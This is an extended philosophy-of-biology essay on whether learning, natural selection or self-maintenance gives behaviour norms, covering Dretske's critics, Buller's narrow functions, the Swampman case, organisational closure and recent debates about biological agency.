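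Daniel Dennett's *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991) challenged the demand for learning. As Butlin reports the objection, it is unclear why learning must establish the relationship between surroundings, internal states and behaviour when evolution or design could do so. An engineer can connect a state to a movement because of what the state indicates, and natural selection can favour such a connection for the same reason.

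The simplest reply is that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents. Butlin finds this unsatisfying, and it mostly restates the verdict that Dennett questions. Butlin suggests that one might also require autonomy, in a sense taken from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. An autonomous system is partly independent of its designers' knowledge or, more generally, of the information that went into its original form. The bird had to learn that red pellets are good to eat, whereas the gilia's response to summer was in place before the plant had lived through one. Learning does add this kind of independence, but it comes in degrees, and someone would still have to explain why agency depends on it.

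A defender of Dretske could also point out that learning involves the individual's own states. This bird's visual state now causes pecking because it was correlated with pellets in front of this bird. The gilia inherited its internal connection, and the states that were useful in the past belonged to other plants. This may be the best reason for treating the cases differently, though it will not persuade anyone who agrees with Millikan that copying is enough to pass on a function.

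The disagreement may be narrower than it looks. Bauer notes that Dretske elsewhere accepts natural functions when discussing representation. Dretske could therefore agree that a gilia whose flowers change colour in March has malfunctioned, and deny only that the colour change is an action. On this reading, learning is one source of norms among several, and Dretske requires it only for agency. He held to this requirement strictly enough to deny that anything artificial could be genuinely intelligent.

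### What does the bird believe?

Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske's account suits animals better than people. They use one of his examples, in which a bird eats a monarch butterfly that has stored a noxious substance from milkweed and soon learns to avoid monarchs. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but do not store the substance. Suppose the bird has eaten several noxious monarchs, a harmless monarch and a viceroy or two, and now has an internal state that makes it avoid all three kinds. That state could represent noxious monarchs, monarchs in general, or anything that looks like a monarch.

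Dretske's rule is that an internal state represents whatever feature explains why the state controls the behaviour. Only noxious monarch butterflies punished the bird, so its state should represent noxious monarchs. But suppose a rat gets food only some of the times it presses a lever while a light flashes. By the same rule, its state would, oddly, represent only the flashes that went with food. Lockery and Stich think the rat plainly learns about the light, since otherwise we could not explain why it keeps pressing when no food comes.

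The alternative, that the state represents everything that sets it off, would mean that it can never misrepresent anything. The bird's state would represent monarchs and viceroys alike, so avoiding a viceroy would be no error. The same difficulty affects the bird that pecks at a glass bead. That bird is mistaken if its state represents red pellets, but not if its state represents small red objects.

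Telling human beliefs apart requires much finer distinctions. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry but did not believe that his mother would be, although Jocasta was his mother. Someone can believe that the stone in a ring is a diamond without being able to tell diamonds from fakes. Lockery and Stich doubt that a history of rewards could determine which of two such beliefs a person has.

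Lockery and Stich still think Dretske found a useful form of explanation for animals. A complete description of the neural steps from stimulus to movement would not explain why one rat presses the lever when the light comes on and its identical twin does not; we need the rats' histories for that. They leave it to further research whether the study of animals also needs the notions of belief and misrepresentation. If it does not, learning could still set a standard for behaviour, which pecking at a bead would fail because it brings no food, but it would be harder to say that anything inside the bird was false.

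### Does the meaning do any work?

Other objections concern Dretske's original aim of showing that beliefs affect what we do because of what they mean. Ludwig argues that on Dretske's account, a state acquires its meaning too late for this. The bird's visual state represents red pellets only after its indicating them has led it to cause pecking, so the fact that it represents pellets cannot explain how it came to cause pecking. The explanation is that it indicated pellets during training. Ludwig considers the reply that mentioning the meaning points us towards the real cause, but asks why we would not then just mention that cause.

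Hofmann and Schulte took this line of argument further in 2014, making three claims. First, if facts about meaning are to be structuring causes, Dretske must distinguish meanings much more finely than seems plausible. Second, even these fine-grained facts are worse candidates for the role than facts about information, such as the fact that the bird's state indicated pellets. This information is part of what gives the state its meaning, but is not the meaning itself. Third, the real structuring cause is co-instantiation, the fact that the two things occurred together, rather than the information. In the bird's case, the connection grew because the visual state and a pellet were present together several times and pecking brought food. Whether the state would also have occurred with pellets on other occasions, as a reliable indicator should, made no difference to what happened in the bird.

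If this is right, the bird's history still explains why it pecks, and we can still ask whether its present behaviour repeats what succeeded in training. But the meaning of the bird's state results from that history and does not cause the pecking. This is a serious problem for Dretske's account of how reasons cause behaviour. It is less of a problem for the claim that learning sets norms, because a standard can apply to a process without helping to cause it.

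Ludwig also points out that one belief can lead to very different behaviour. Someone who believes you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you back or plan your downfall, depending on their other beliefs and desires. Dretske's basic account explains why a state causes the kind of movement it came to cause during learning, but people constantly act on their beliefs in new ways. Dretske could say that learning gives the state a more flexible role in producing behaviour, in combination with other states. But then learning can no longer be modelled as the simple strengthening of one connection, and Ludwig doubts that there is a good replacement for that model.

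According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many critics have made a related complaint. They say that Dretske explains why a type of state causes a type of movement, but we wanted to know how meaning contributes to each particular movement. Ludwig adds that when we ask why someone opened a window, we do not seem to be asking about their distant past. We would still explain a person's actions by their reasons even if we were convinced that the person had existed for only five minutes.

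### Learning and the neural snapshot

In *Beyond Mechanism*, Potter and Mitchell (2025) use Dretske's distinction to criticise how neuroscientists often think about causes. With optogenetics, a technique for activating or silencing chosen neurons, researchers can produce or prevent a behaviour in an animal. Potter and Mitchell object to concluding from this that the activity of these neurons is the cause of the behaviour. They call this the "driving" view, in which each neuron sets off the next, like falling dominoes.

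Potter and Mitchell object that whether a neuron fires depends not only on the signals that reach it, but also on the strengths of its synapses and its current electrical state. The neuroscientist Peter Tse calls the last two the neuron's criteria for firing. If these criteria change, the same signals can make the neuron fire on one occasion and not on another. An optogenetic experiment therefore reveals a triggering cause that works only because the rest of the nervous system is arranged in a certain way. To explain the behaviour fully, they argue, we must also describe that arrangement and the past events that produced it.

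These past events include evolution and learning. A lamprey moves away from a large looming shadow and towards a small moving object. Its neural circuits explain how it does this, but the history of its species explains why it flees such shadows rather than approaching them. In *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022), Potter and Mitchell make the same point about bacteria that swim towards food, and say that natural selection and learning both do "causal design work". They therefore allow evolution to supply structuring causes of behaviour, as Dennett's objection suggests it could. They conclude that the causes of an organism's behaviour extend through time, so its state at a single instant cannot fully explain what it does.

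Their case is strongest against explanations that mention only the firing of a few neurons. But a more detailed description of the animal's present state could also include the strengths of its synapses. The history would then explain why the synapses have those strengths. If behaviour is a process in which one thing causes another, as Dretske thought, this is part of explaining the behaviour. Someone who only wants to predict or control the animal's next movement may not need to know it.

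In the 2022 paper, Potter and Mitchell also make a stronger claim, that neural patterns have causal power only because of what they mean to the organism. They argue that many different patterns of firing can have the same effect on the neurons that receive them, so the effect depends on the general type of pattern and not on its exact details. This shows that some details do not matter, but it does not show that the type of pattern has its effect because of its meaning. If meaning depends on history, the claim also faces the problem that Ludwig raised for Dretske. Two synapses with the same physical properties would pass on a signal in the same way, even if training had produced one and an accident the other.

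## Whether past history can explain present behaviour

What holds for two matching synapses, one trained and one accidental, should hold for whole animals. If two birds are alike inside and sit in the same cage, they will peck alike, whatever happened to each of them last month. It is then hard to see what learning or selection adds to an explanation of the pecking. A critic of historical norms can put this as an argument:

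1. A system's present state and surroundings fix what it does now.
2. Two systems can share a present state and surroundings but differ in their histories.
3. Whatever can differ while behaviour stays the same makes no causal difference to behaviour.
4. So norms that depend on history do not causally explain behaviour.

Buller (1997), in *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology*, sets out why a psychologist might want to explain behaviour by internal states alone. Conditions outside an individual can affect its behaviour only by affecting its internal states, and the same conditions can affect two individuals differently, depending on their other internal states. A complete causal explanation therefore needs to mention only the internal states.

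*It Is What You Think* (Lalor 1997) uses two comparisons to show why one might doubt that past history can explain present behaviour. In the first, which comes from Dretske, a brick from Hoboken breaks a window, and its origin has nothing to do with why the window broke. In the second, a shopkeeper accepts a genuine $20 bill because of how it looks and would accept a good forgery for the same reason, so the history that makes the bill genuine seems not to explain why the shopkeeper accepts it.

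### Are the premises true?

The claim that present conditions fix behaviour is close to what physics leads us to expect. If chance plays a part, present conditions fix the probabilities instead, and the past still adds nothing. But past events can still be causes. In a row of falling dominoes, the movement of the ninth settles whether the tenth falls, yet whoever pushed the first one still made the tenth fall. By Buller's reasoning, a poison someone drank on Monday would not explain their death on Wednesday, because by Wednesday the liver damage was enough to kill them. People react differently to the same poison, which is a reason to include the liver in the explanation alongside the poison.

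The second premise is easy to accept for simple parts such as synapses. For whole organisms, it requires an accident that nobody has ever seen. Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) reports that biologists laugh at the idea. Mixing the right ingredients does not produce large molecules such as haemoglobin, which need long chains of reactions in the right order. Physics may allow a body's decay in a swamp to run in reverse, but Millikan jokes that the resulting creature would run backwards too, with its cells getting younger. However, the critic needs only two birds whose brains match in every respect that affects pecking, not an exact duplicate. One bird could have learned to peck at red pellets, and the other could have acquired the same connection through a freak injury.

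The third premise fails to distinguish past events from the present fact of having had a certain past. The premise is false for past events. A tipped lantern can cause a fire that burns down a barn, even if a lightning strike would have burned it in just the same way. The premise is much more plausible for the present fact. A bill's size and colour act on the shopkeeper, but being genuine is not a further feature that does so.

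One might also question whether behaviour stays the same. Two women could make identical movements while one flees a charging rhino and the other tries to win an Olympic race. Lalor also imagines a man who wants charcoal briquettes but does not know what they are made of. He finds a dealer in the phone book and buys what the dealer certifies as briquettes. In a community where people used the word for something else, the same inner state would lead him to a different substance. Lalor concludes that what a mental state can bring about depends partly on things outside the head, and criticises Dretske and Dennett for conceding that it does not.

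This is a good objection to explaining behaviour by inner states alone, but it gives less support to explaining behaviour by history. The dealer and the phone book are part of the man's present surroundings, which the critic's first premise already includes. A defender of historical norms would have to show that two animals with the same inner states and surroundings could still behave differently. Their behaviour could differ only when described in terms that mention the past, such as "repeating what worked before".

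Lalor reports another reply, from the philosopher Colin Allen. Any single forged bill may work as well as a genuine one, but if most bills were forged, shopkeepers would stop accepting any of them. Each bill therefore works only if most bills are genuine. Similarly, a bird with an accidental connection may peck as well as a trained one, but birds would not generally peck at red pellets if pecking had never brought them food. On this account, history helps produce the general pattern, but the account requires past successes and not a norm.

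### This movement, or being built to move this way

Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes offers a way to accept most of the critic's argument. The bird's present state explains this movement, but even a complete account of the movement leaves out why the bird is built to move this way, which its training explains.

The reply works for the events of the training, which caused the bird to be as it is, but not for the norm that makes pecking at a glass bead a mistake. Like the meaning in Ludwig's objection, the norm results from the training, so it comes too late to have produced the connection.

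Suppose a runner won a marathon in 1990 and ruined her knee doing so. Her knee hurts today because the race damaged it, not because the race made her a former champion. The bird's training also had two results, a connection in its brain and a standard for its pecking, and only the connection moves its head. Dretske's reply therefore shows how past events can cause present behaviour, but not how the norm can.

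Buller denies that natural selection is even a remote cause of anything a particular animal does. An animal gets its traits by inheriting genes and developing. Selection then removes some of the animals that these processes have produced, which changes how common a trait is in the next generation. Buller therefore counts an animal's development, but not selection, as a structuring cause of its behaviour.

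Buller's main opponent is Karen Neander, who argued that selection can help cause an individual's traits when it acts repeatedly. Suppose that each organism in an imaginary species has one parent, and that a trait requires three mutations. Selection spreads the first mutation through the whole population, and then the second. When the third occurs, it is almost certainly in an organism that already has the other two. Without selection, the three mutations would have been far less likely to occur together, so Neander counts selection among the causes of the trait in today's organisms.

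Buller answers that selection made it more likely that some organism would get the full set of mutations, but not that this particular ancestor would. That ancestor had the full set because its parent had two of the mutations and the third then occurred. This seems right if we are asking why that individual, rather than another, has the trait. But selection depends on how animals compare with one another, and the history also includes what happened to individual animals. If a duckling's grandmother survived because she stayed near her own mother, her survival is plainly one of the reasons the duckling exists and has the mechanism it inherited. Millikan can say that past performances of a function are among the causes of a present animal even if selection, strictly speaking, is not.

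### Causing, explaining and setting a standard

"History matters to behaviour" can mean at least three things: that past events caused the behaviour, that citing the past explains it, or that the past makes the behaviour correct or mistaken. Each can be true without the others.

When a duckling follows a boot, for example, its earlier exposure to the boot causes and helps to explain this behaviour but does not set a standard for it. If Buller is right about selection, selection explains why imprinting is common among ducklings but does not cause any particular duckling to imprint. A deaf ear is defective by the standard of earlier ears, but a recent infection may explain its deafness.

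The critic concludes that norms do not causally explain behaviour. This is compatible with the claim that history makes actions correct or mistaken, so someone who holds only that claim can accept all four steps of the argument. But if a norm never makes a difference to what happens, we need some other reason for scientists to mention norms when they explain how an animal works.

Neander argues, most fully in her 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, that functions fixed by past selection are relevant to explaining how a body or brain works, which she calls operational explanation. Critics had said they are irrelevant, since a heart's history does not help it to pump. Neander agrees that having a function gives a part no causal power, and that the part's effects come from its present structure and dispositions. But real toads vary, and many are ill, injured or malformed. A physiologist explaining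 how toads find worms therefore describes a toad's visual system in working order, rather than the system of one individual, and perhaps no single toad matches that description in every detail.

To describe that system, the physiologist must decide which activities of its parts to include and which departures count as damage. Neander thinks the functions of the parts settle this. By saying that some cells have the function of helping the toad detect prey, the physiologist picks out one of the many things the cells do, and can treat a toad in which they fail as impaired rather than as a second type of toad. The norm guides how the physiologist constructs the explanation, while the parts mentioned in the explanation cause the behaviour.

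Biologists can seldom find out how selection acted on a structure in the past, though they can often find out what the structure does today. If physiologists had to establish the history first, they could hardly begin. Neander can reply, as Millikan did about Harvey and the heart, that people can recognise a function without knowing what makes it one. A harder question is whether the standard has to come from selection. A physiologist could build the model of a toad in working order from what most toads do, or from what keeps a toad alive. Neander's argument explains how a norm without causal power can be useful in physiology, but rival theories of where norms come from could use it too.

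### Buller's narrow functions

Buller accepts that past selection gives mechanisms their functions, but argues that these functions, which he calls narrow functions, concern only what a mechanism does at the edge of the organism. If he is right, evolutionary psychologists can describe what a mechanism is for without mentioning the world outside the organism.

His main example is a chameleon. A mechanism in its body moves pigments in the skin, which makes the skin match the background, which makes the chameleon hard to see, which keeps predators from eating it. Millikan counts all four effects as functions of the mechanism, because selection favoured it for the last, which it achieved through the other three. Buller thinks its only function is the first, moving the pigments in response to the light reaching the skin.

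Buller's first argument uses repairs to identify a part's function. If a lamp stays dark because its bulb has gone, nobody replaces the switch, since it still does its job of passing current to the wire. Buller generalises from this that a part's function is what it does in every case where the larger system breaks down but the part needs no repair. If someone covers a patch of a chameleon's skin, the patch turns pale and no longer matches the background. We restore the match by uncovering the skin and leave the colour-changing mechanism alone, so matching the background is not the mechanism's function.

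He also looks at what a mechanism controls. A video recorder turns its spindle only if it holds a cassette, so it checks for one condition of rewinding, but it will turn the spindle even if the tape has snapped. The chameleon's mechanism does not check for predators or anything else beyond the skin. Selection can favour the mechanism even if not every colour change helps. An investor who copies everything a tycoon buys can grow rich while losing money on many purchases. In the same way, changing colour can be a good strategy overall even if there is usually no predator to hide from.

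Finally, Buller imagines chameleons that have no predators and whose colour changes help them catch wary prey. They have the same mechanism as real chameleons, and he thinks it has the same function. The colour change is useful for a different reason, though, and that reason explains why selection favoured the mechanism.

The two views differ on where mistakes lie. Some bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen contain a chain of about twenty magnetic particles, which works like a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere the needle points north and downward, so the bacterium swims down into water with little oxygen. If someone moves it to the southern hemisphere, it swims up and dies. Millikan would say the needle has failed to perform its function because a condition it relied on was missing. Buller says the needle's function is to line the bacterium up with the strongest magnetic pull at its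 surface, and that it has done this perfectly. By Buller's reasoning, a duckling's imprinting mechanism would do its job when it stores the look of a boot, and only the duckling's following of the boot would fail to perform its function.

Buller's account fits the way we talk about repairs, and few people would call the bacterium's needle faulty. But the standard that a narrow function sets for an inner process still comes from the past. The repair rule works only if we already know what counts as a breakdown of the larger system. Buller sees that this could lead to a regress, and stops it by appealing to the increase in fitness for which selection favoured the whole arrangement.

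Buller also limits the argument to mechanisms that natural selection has made standard in a species. He allows that if the brain selects among its own connections during an animal's life, the functions of those connections may always involve the outside world. The bird that learned about red pellets could be such a case. He does not offer a general defence of explaining behaviour by inner states, because he thinks psychology contains many research programmes with different aims.

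### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson described the most famous case of a creature with the right internal structure but no history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. Millikan had used a similar case in 1984, involving a chance duplicate of the reader.

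Davidson and Millikan both denied that the duplicate has any thoughts, but for different reasons. Davidson wrote that it "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". It lacks a personal past with people and things, which it would presumably begin to acquire immediately. Millikan was more concerned with its lack of ancestors. None of its organs evolved to do anything, so nothing determines whether it uses its brain correctly. She writes that if its brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Lalor (1998) notes in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* that for Millikan and Neander even experience would not give the duplicate thoughts, because a creature whose brain has no functions can only behave as if it were learning.

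This conclusion keeps the theory simple, but it is hard to believe. Lalor imagines a man having a heart attack at the moment when a duplicate of him forms, and both clutch their chests. According to the theory, something is wrong with the man but not with the duplicate, because the duplicate's heart is not supposed to do anything. A doctor who came across the pair would think something was wrong with both.

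Other philosophers, whom Lalor calls Swampman intuitionists, say the duplicate has thoughts from the first moment, so any theory that denies this must be false. Jerry Fodor's theory supports them, because it requires only the right internal state and the right lawful relations to things in the environment. The intuition is strong, but its defenders must explain what makes the duplicate's thoughts about one thing and not another, and therefore when those thoughts are mistaken. They usually appeal to what the duplicate would respond to. Millikan objects that this depends on the situations we imagine. Swampman would have his "rabbit" thought in response to rabbits in a meadow, but in response to machines at a testing ground for mechanical rabbits. To count only the meadow, we need an idea of normal conditions, and she thinks only a history can supply one. She concedes that she is mostly challenging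 her opponents to do better, but the challenge is fair.

Lalor looks for a position between these two. Suppose Davidson was about to wave away a fly when the lightning struck, and a fly is near Swampman too. Lalor holds that Swampman's states are about nothing at the first instant, but are about the fly a moment later, when its eyes are tracking the fly and its hand is moving in response. On this view, evolution and learning are two ways a causal process can bring an organism into harmony with its surroundings, and a single act may be another. This preserves most of the intuition but still requires a history, though a very short one. But if tracking the fly is what first makes the state about flies, it is hard to see how that first use could have been a mistake.

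Millikan also argues that Swampman has no bearing on a theory of what thoughts are. Sciences study what she calls real kinds, groups whose members are alike for a good reason, so we can learn about many members by examining a few. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one because frogs share ancestors and similar pressures have kept them alike. Davidson and Swampman form a real kind because they have the same inner structure, and Davidson and the reader form another because both are human. But it does not follow that Swampman and the reader belong to one together. If beliefs are a real kind whose members are alike because of their history, then Swampman's states do not belong to it, just as a liquid that only looked like water would not be water. Neander and Papineau have defended historical theories in similar terms.

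This defence requires Millikan to show that the sciences of the mind really rely on a shared history. Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, accepts that Swampman cannot serve as an example of a creature with thoughts, but uses him to test whether explanations in cognitive science still succeed when the evolutionary history is removed. Neuroscientists use the same method to find out whether an animal needs a brain area for some task: they remove the area and see whether the animal can still perform the task.

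Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling either group of scientists which subject it has. Both groups study memory and navigation, record brain activity and build models of how the brain represents things. Richmond sees no way in which the group studying Swampman would do worse, and concludes that such explanations do not rely on a history of selection. If we should define representation by its role in these explanations, we should leave selection out of the definition. He does not extend this conclusion to every question in cognitive science, since some are about how a brain evolved.

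This seriously challenges Millikan's claim about what science needs, and it also raises a difficulty for Neander. It is weaker evidence that Swampman can make mistakes. The scientists take their subject for an ordinary man, so they will judge its memory and its heart by human standards. If they learned where it came from, they could still explain how a clot was blocking blood flow to its heart muscle. But to say that something had gone wrong, they would need a standard that did not depend on ancestry. One possible standard is that the creature will die unless its heart keeps pumping.

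## Norms set by a system's own self-maintenance

Some philosophers and biologists think Swampman's heart is subject to a standard simply because Swampman will die if it stops. In their view, an organism's norms come from what it must do to keep existing, and a part or activity fails when it does not contribute what the organism needs from it.

*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1790 that each part of an organism is both a means and an end for the others. The philosopher Hans Jonas later stressed that organisms exist only as long as they keep doing something. Unlike a stone, which lasts if nothing happens to it, an animal lasts only if its body keeps working. The body therefore has to do certain things, whether or not anyone has a use for the animal.

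### The heart and the body that feeds it

A system has organisational closure when each of its parts helps maintain the others and depends on them for its own maintenance. The heart pumps blood through the lungs, where the blood takes up oxygen, and through the gut wall, where it takes up nutrients. The blood carries both to the rest of the body, including the breathing muscles and the heart itself. Heart cells use these supplies to contract and to replace worn-out proteins, so the heart continues to exist partly because of its own earlier pumping.

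The self-maintenance account doesn't mention ancestors, but it still fits Wright's formula, in which a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. It also correctly implies that making a thumping sound is not a function of the heart, since no other part of the body needs the sound to keep going.

Boorse's leaking hose is harder to exclude, because the leak and the unconscious scientist seem to support each other. The gas stops the only person who might close the hole, but the hole needs no upkeep and would stay open for years in an empty room. A heart, by contrast, soon begins to decay outside a body. If closure requires that each part would break down without the others, the leak does not have closure. This could justify Shea's decision to count contributions to survival only in organisms.

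Rain, lakes and clouds also depend on one another to persist. To exclude them, defenders of closure usually appeal to constraints, structures that channel a process and outlast it, as an artery wall channels blood. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* describes living systems as networks of constraints that together produce and maintain themselves. Rain, lakes and clouds are mostly the same water in different places, and do not build one another. A candle flame draws in the wax and air it needs but does not make its own wick.

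### How much history this requires

Closure competes with natural selection as a source of norms because it concerns what a part does for this organism rather than what similar parts did for its ancestors. The two standards can conflict. Suppose the farmer notices the duckling following the boot, and feeds it and keeps it warm. The duckling is still making a mistake by the standard of selection, but it is doing well by the standard of self-maintenance, because following the boot keeps it alive.

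They agree about Buller's magnetic bacterium, which dies when someone moves it to the southern hemisphere. If the function of its magnetic needle is to help keep the bacterium alive, the needle has failed, and we can say so without knowing how such bacteria evolved.

Self-maintenance still takes time. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, remark that a snapshot of such a system would show only a dead one. The explanation also runs from past to present, since the heart's pumping last week explains why it exists this week. Nahas therefore classes the closure account with other theories that explain why something exists by the effects it has had. The closure account requires a history of only minutes or days, rather than the generations that Millikan's requires.

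Lalor's example of a duplicate that forms in the middle of a heart attack shows why some history may be necessary. The duplicate will die unless blood reaches its brain, but this does not identify the heart as the failing organ, since its heart has never pumped and its liver is not pumping either. The natural reason for singling out the heart is that hearts do the pumping in bodies like this one, which appeals to other bodies and their past. If the duplicate's heart had beaten normally for even a minute, its own past would be enough to identify the heart as the organ that is failing.

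Another objection, from Fulda, is that a system can malfunction without ceasing to exist. An animal that fails to catch an insect, or to lower its temperature slightly, will probably survive, so it is unclear why it had to succeed. A defender can reply that the norm applies to eating in general, not to catching each insect, and that a weak heart leaves an animal less able to survive an infection or a chase. This reply handles many cases, but it turns a sharp condition, existing or not existing, into a matter of degree.

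### Three conditions for agency

A heart can meet or fail to meet a standard without being an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues propose three conditions that a system must satisfy to count as an agent.

The first is individuality, which means that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings without needing an observer to define the boundary. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A cell, by contrast, makes its own membrane, and its processes depend on one another, while the surrounding water is not part of this mutual dependence.

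They call the second interactional asymmetry, which means that the system must be the active side of its exchanges with the environment. Using up energy is not a good test of this, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Measuring which side has more influence does not work either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in almost the same way, with gravity in charge for nearly the whole time. The difference is that the diver brought the fall about. Barandiaran and colleagues express this in three equations:

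- dS/dt = F<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)
- dE/dt = G<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)
- Δp = H<sub>T</sub>(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that determine how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third equation breaks this symmetry because, during some period T, the agent's own state changes p, which is one or more of the conditions in Q. For example, the diver's leg muscles remove the support of the ground, and the first two equations then describe a fall. The agent must make such changes repeatedly and systematically, though not all the time.

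The third condition, normativity, requires the system to regulate these exchanges by its own norms. The table gives their judgments on five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
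| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Barandiaran and colleagues then define an organisation that would meet all three. It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network also depends on conditions in its environment, and it changes its exchanges with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes.

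In a bacterium such as *E. coli*, chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together, which makes the bacterium an individual. It swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. When the concentration of sugar is rising, it changes how its flagella rotate so that it tumbles less often and tends to drift towards the sugar. This makes it the active side of the exchange with its surroundings, even though it has no map of them and detects only whether a chemical is becoming more or less concentrated. The norm arises because the sugar feeds the reactions that maintain the membrane and the flagella.

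Suppose the water contains a chemical that the bacterium cannot digest but that sets off the same sensors as sugar, so the bacterium swims towards it. A local explanation would cover this swim and a swim towards sugar in the same terms. The self-maintenance account passes the error test by counting only the swim towards the chemical as a failure, since that swim brings in nothing that keeps the bacterium going.

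People do many things that don't help them stay alive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by letting the network consist of things other than chemical reactions, such as patterns of brain activity, habits or social customs. A smoker's habit, for example, might set a norm because each cigarette helps to maintain the habit. It then takes little for a system to have norms. If a self-sustaining rhythm in a loop of brain circuits causes a tremor, each shake might also count as a success for the loop. To keep their verdict on the tremor, Barandiaran and colleagues would have to explain why the loop has no norms of its own.

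### Goals that are not causes

The philosopher Denis Walsh starts from the behaviour of a whole organism in its surroundings rather than from its internal organisation. In this ecological view, as Fulda presents it, a goal is a state that a system tends to reach and keep under many conditions. The system does this by choosing from a repertoire of responses according to its affordances, the features of its situation that help or hinder it. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle turns. An amoeba hunts in a similar way with entirely different machinery.

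The goal explains the means because the means depend on the goal. The cheetah turned left because, in those circumstances, it had to turn left to catch the gazelle. If catching the gazelle had required a right turn, the cheetah would have turned right, and if it had been trying to reach a water hole, it would have done something else. Fulda calls this relation hypothetical necessity and denies that it is causal. The catch has not happened when the cheetah turns, and may never happen, so it cannot cause the turn.

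This would answer the critic who says that norms explain nothing because they cause nothing. But an experimenter can change a cheetah's goal only by changing something in the cheetah or its past, for example by making it thirsty. The critic can say that the thirst explains the new behaviour, and that talk of goals is a summary of many such causes. We still learn from the summary what cheetahs and amoebas have in common, which we would not learn from a description of muscles or membranes.

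The ecological view is less helpful for judging whether a goal is the right one. A duckling imprinted on a boot goes around obstacles to reach it and speeds up when the boot does. By Walsh's definition, being near the boot seems to be the duckling's goal, and it achieves that goal very well. Nahas, who builds on Walsh's view, says that agents pursue a whole way of life, in which their many goals have to fit together. Following a boot might then be a mistake because it does not fit with the rest of a duck's life. This verdict is more sensible, but it requires an account of what determines a duck's way of life, and the duck's ancestry is an obvious candidate.

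A guided missile also adjusts its path to reach a target. Fulda says its goal comes from its designers, but nothing in its behaviour shows this. He proposes combining the two accounts, using the ecological view to define agency and closure to explain what kind of physical system has it. He compares agency to viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey, water and milk all have viscosity, and physicists can study it without knowing what molecules a fluid contains, although the molecules produce it. The proposal is promising, but the two accounts still disagree about cases such as the missile, and closure seems to be what settles them.

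Tahar (2022), in *Biological constraints as norms in evolution*, applies the notion of a constraint to the history of life. Constraints keep an organism stable, but they also steer how its lineage can change. For example, the soft gaps between the bones of a baby's skull come from the way vertebrate skeletons develop, and mammals later benefited from them because they let the skull change shape during birth. Tahar argues that such constraints result from evolution and open new directions for it, and that we should think of them as norms, partly because organisms incorporate them into the way they live.

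A constraint does not set a norm, in the sense used here, just by making a new direction of evolution possible. A lineage that never makes use of its flexible skulls has not failed at anything. Once birth relies on the gaps between skull bones, a baby whose skull bones fuse too early does have something wrong with it. But that standard comes from what birth now requires, or from selection for easier births. The older constraint explains only why flexible skulls were available as a solution.

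### The case against biological agency

DiFrisco and Gawne (*Biological agency*, *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025) criticise the growing literature on organisms as agents. They reject the claim that every organism, with or without a nervous system, directs itself towards goals in a way that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

On one view, there are only two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which selection explains, and the pursuit of goals that an animal represents in its mind, which perhaps very few species can do. Behaviour alone cannot reveal any further goals. Animals tend towards death under a wide range of conditions, and disturbances rarely prevent it for long, but nobody thinks death is their goal. Mistakes do not reveal further goals either. Some insects lay their eggs on glass panes or car bonnets, apparently taking them for water. Past selection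 explains why they respond to such surfaces, and a change in their surroundings explains why the response now fails.

One of DiFrisco and Gawne's examples is especially awkward for norms of self-maintenance. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that they develop anaemia, heavy loads of parasites and bleeding in the gut. They die soon after the breeding season, while males kept from mating live longer. DiFrisco and Gawne say we can tell whether this behaviour is adaptive only by counting offspring. By the standard of self-maintenance, the males are making a fatal mistake, yet biologists wouldn't call them defective. A defender could say that the lineage, not the individual, maintains itself. But then the norm depends on reproduction, and the account becomes hard to distinguish from one based on selection.

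DiFrisco and Gawne also deny that agency calls for a special, non-mechanistic kind of explanation. Defenders of such explanations point out that a part's behaviour often depends on the whole. A stem cell, for instance, turns into different types of cell in different tissues. Biologists explain this by including signals from the surrounding tissue in the mechanism. Mechanisms can also explain how a whole influences its parts. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes the channels in it, and the channels in turn change the voltage. By contrast, saying that a body has the goal of healing its wounds does not help predict when a wound will fail to heal.

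Finally, DiFrisco and Gawne criticize self-determination, the idea that the organism as a whole causes what its parts do. Testing this would require altering the whole without altering any part, which is impossible. Researchers often trace what a whole animal does to one part of it. For example, a small group of neurons largely controls a mammal's daily rhythms. In response to writers who say that *E. coli* "chooses" to digest lactose when glucose is scarce, DiFrisco and Gawne point out that some lifeless chemical mixtures also switch between stable states.

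In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that they have misunderstood what agency is. He agrees that organisms work by evolved mechanisms, and treats agency as something those mechanisms produce. Nobody dismisses photosynthesis because one could describe the light-absorbing molecules instead. Natural selection gave animals vision, but a good explanation of vision also needs optics and neuroscience. Likewise, knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares does not tell us whether a particular fox will give up because it is tired or has young to look after. Ball thinks a theory of agency could explain how animals weigh such things.

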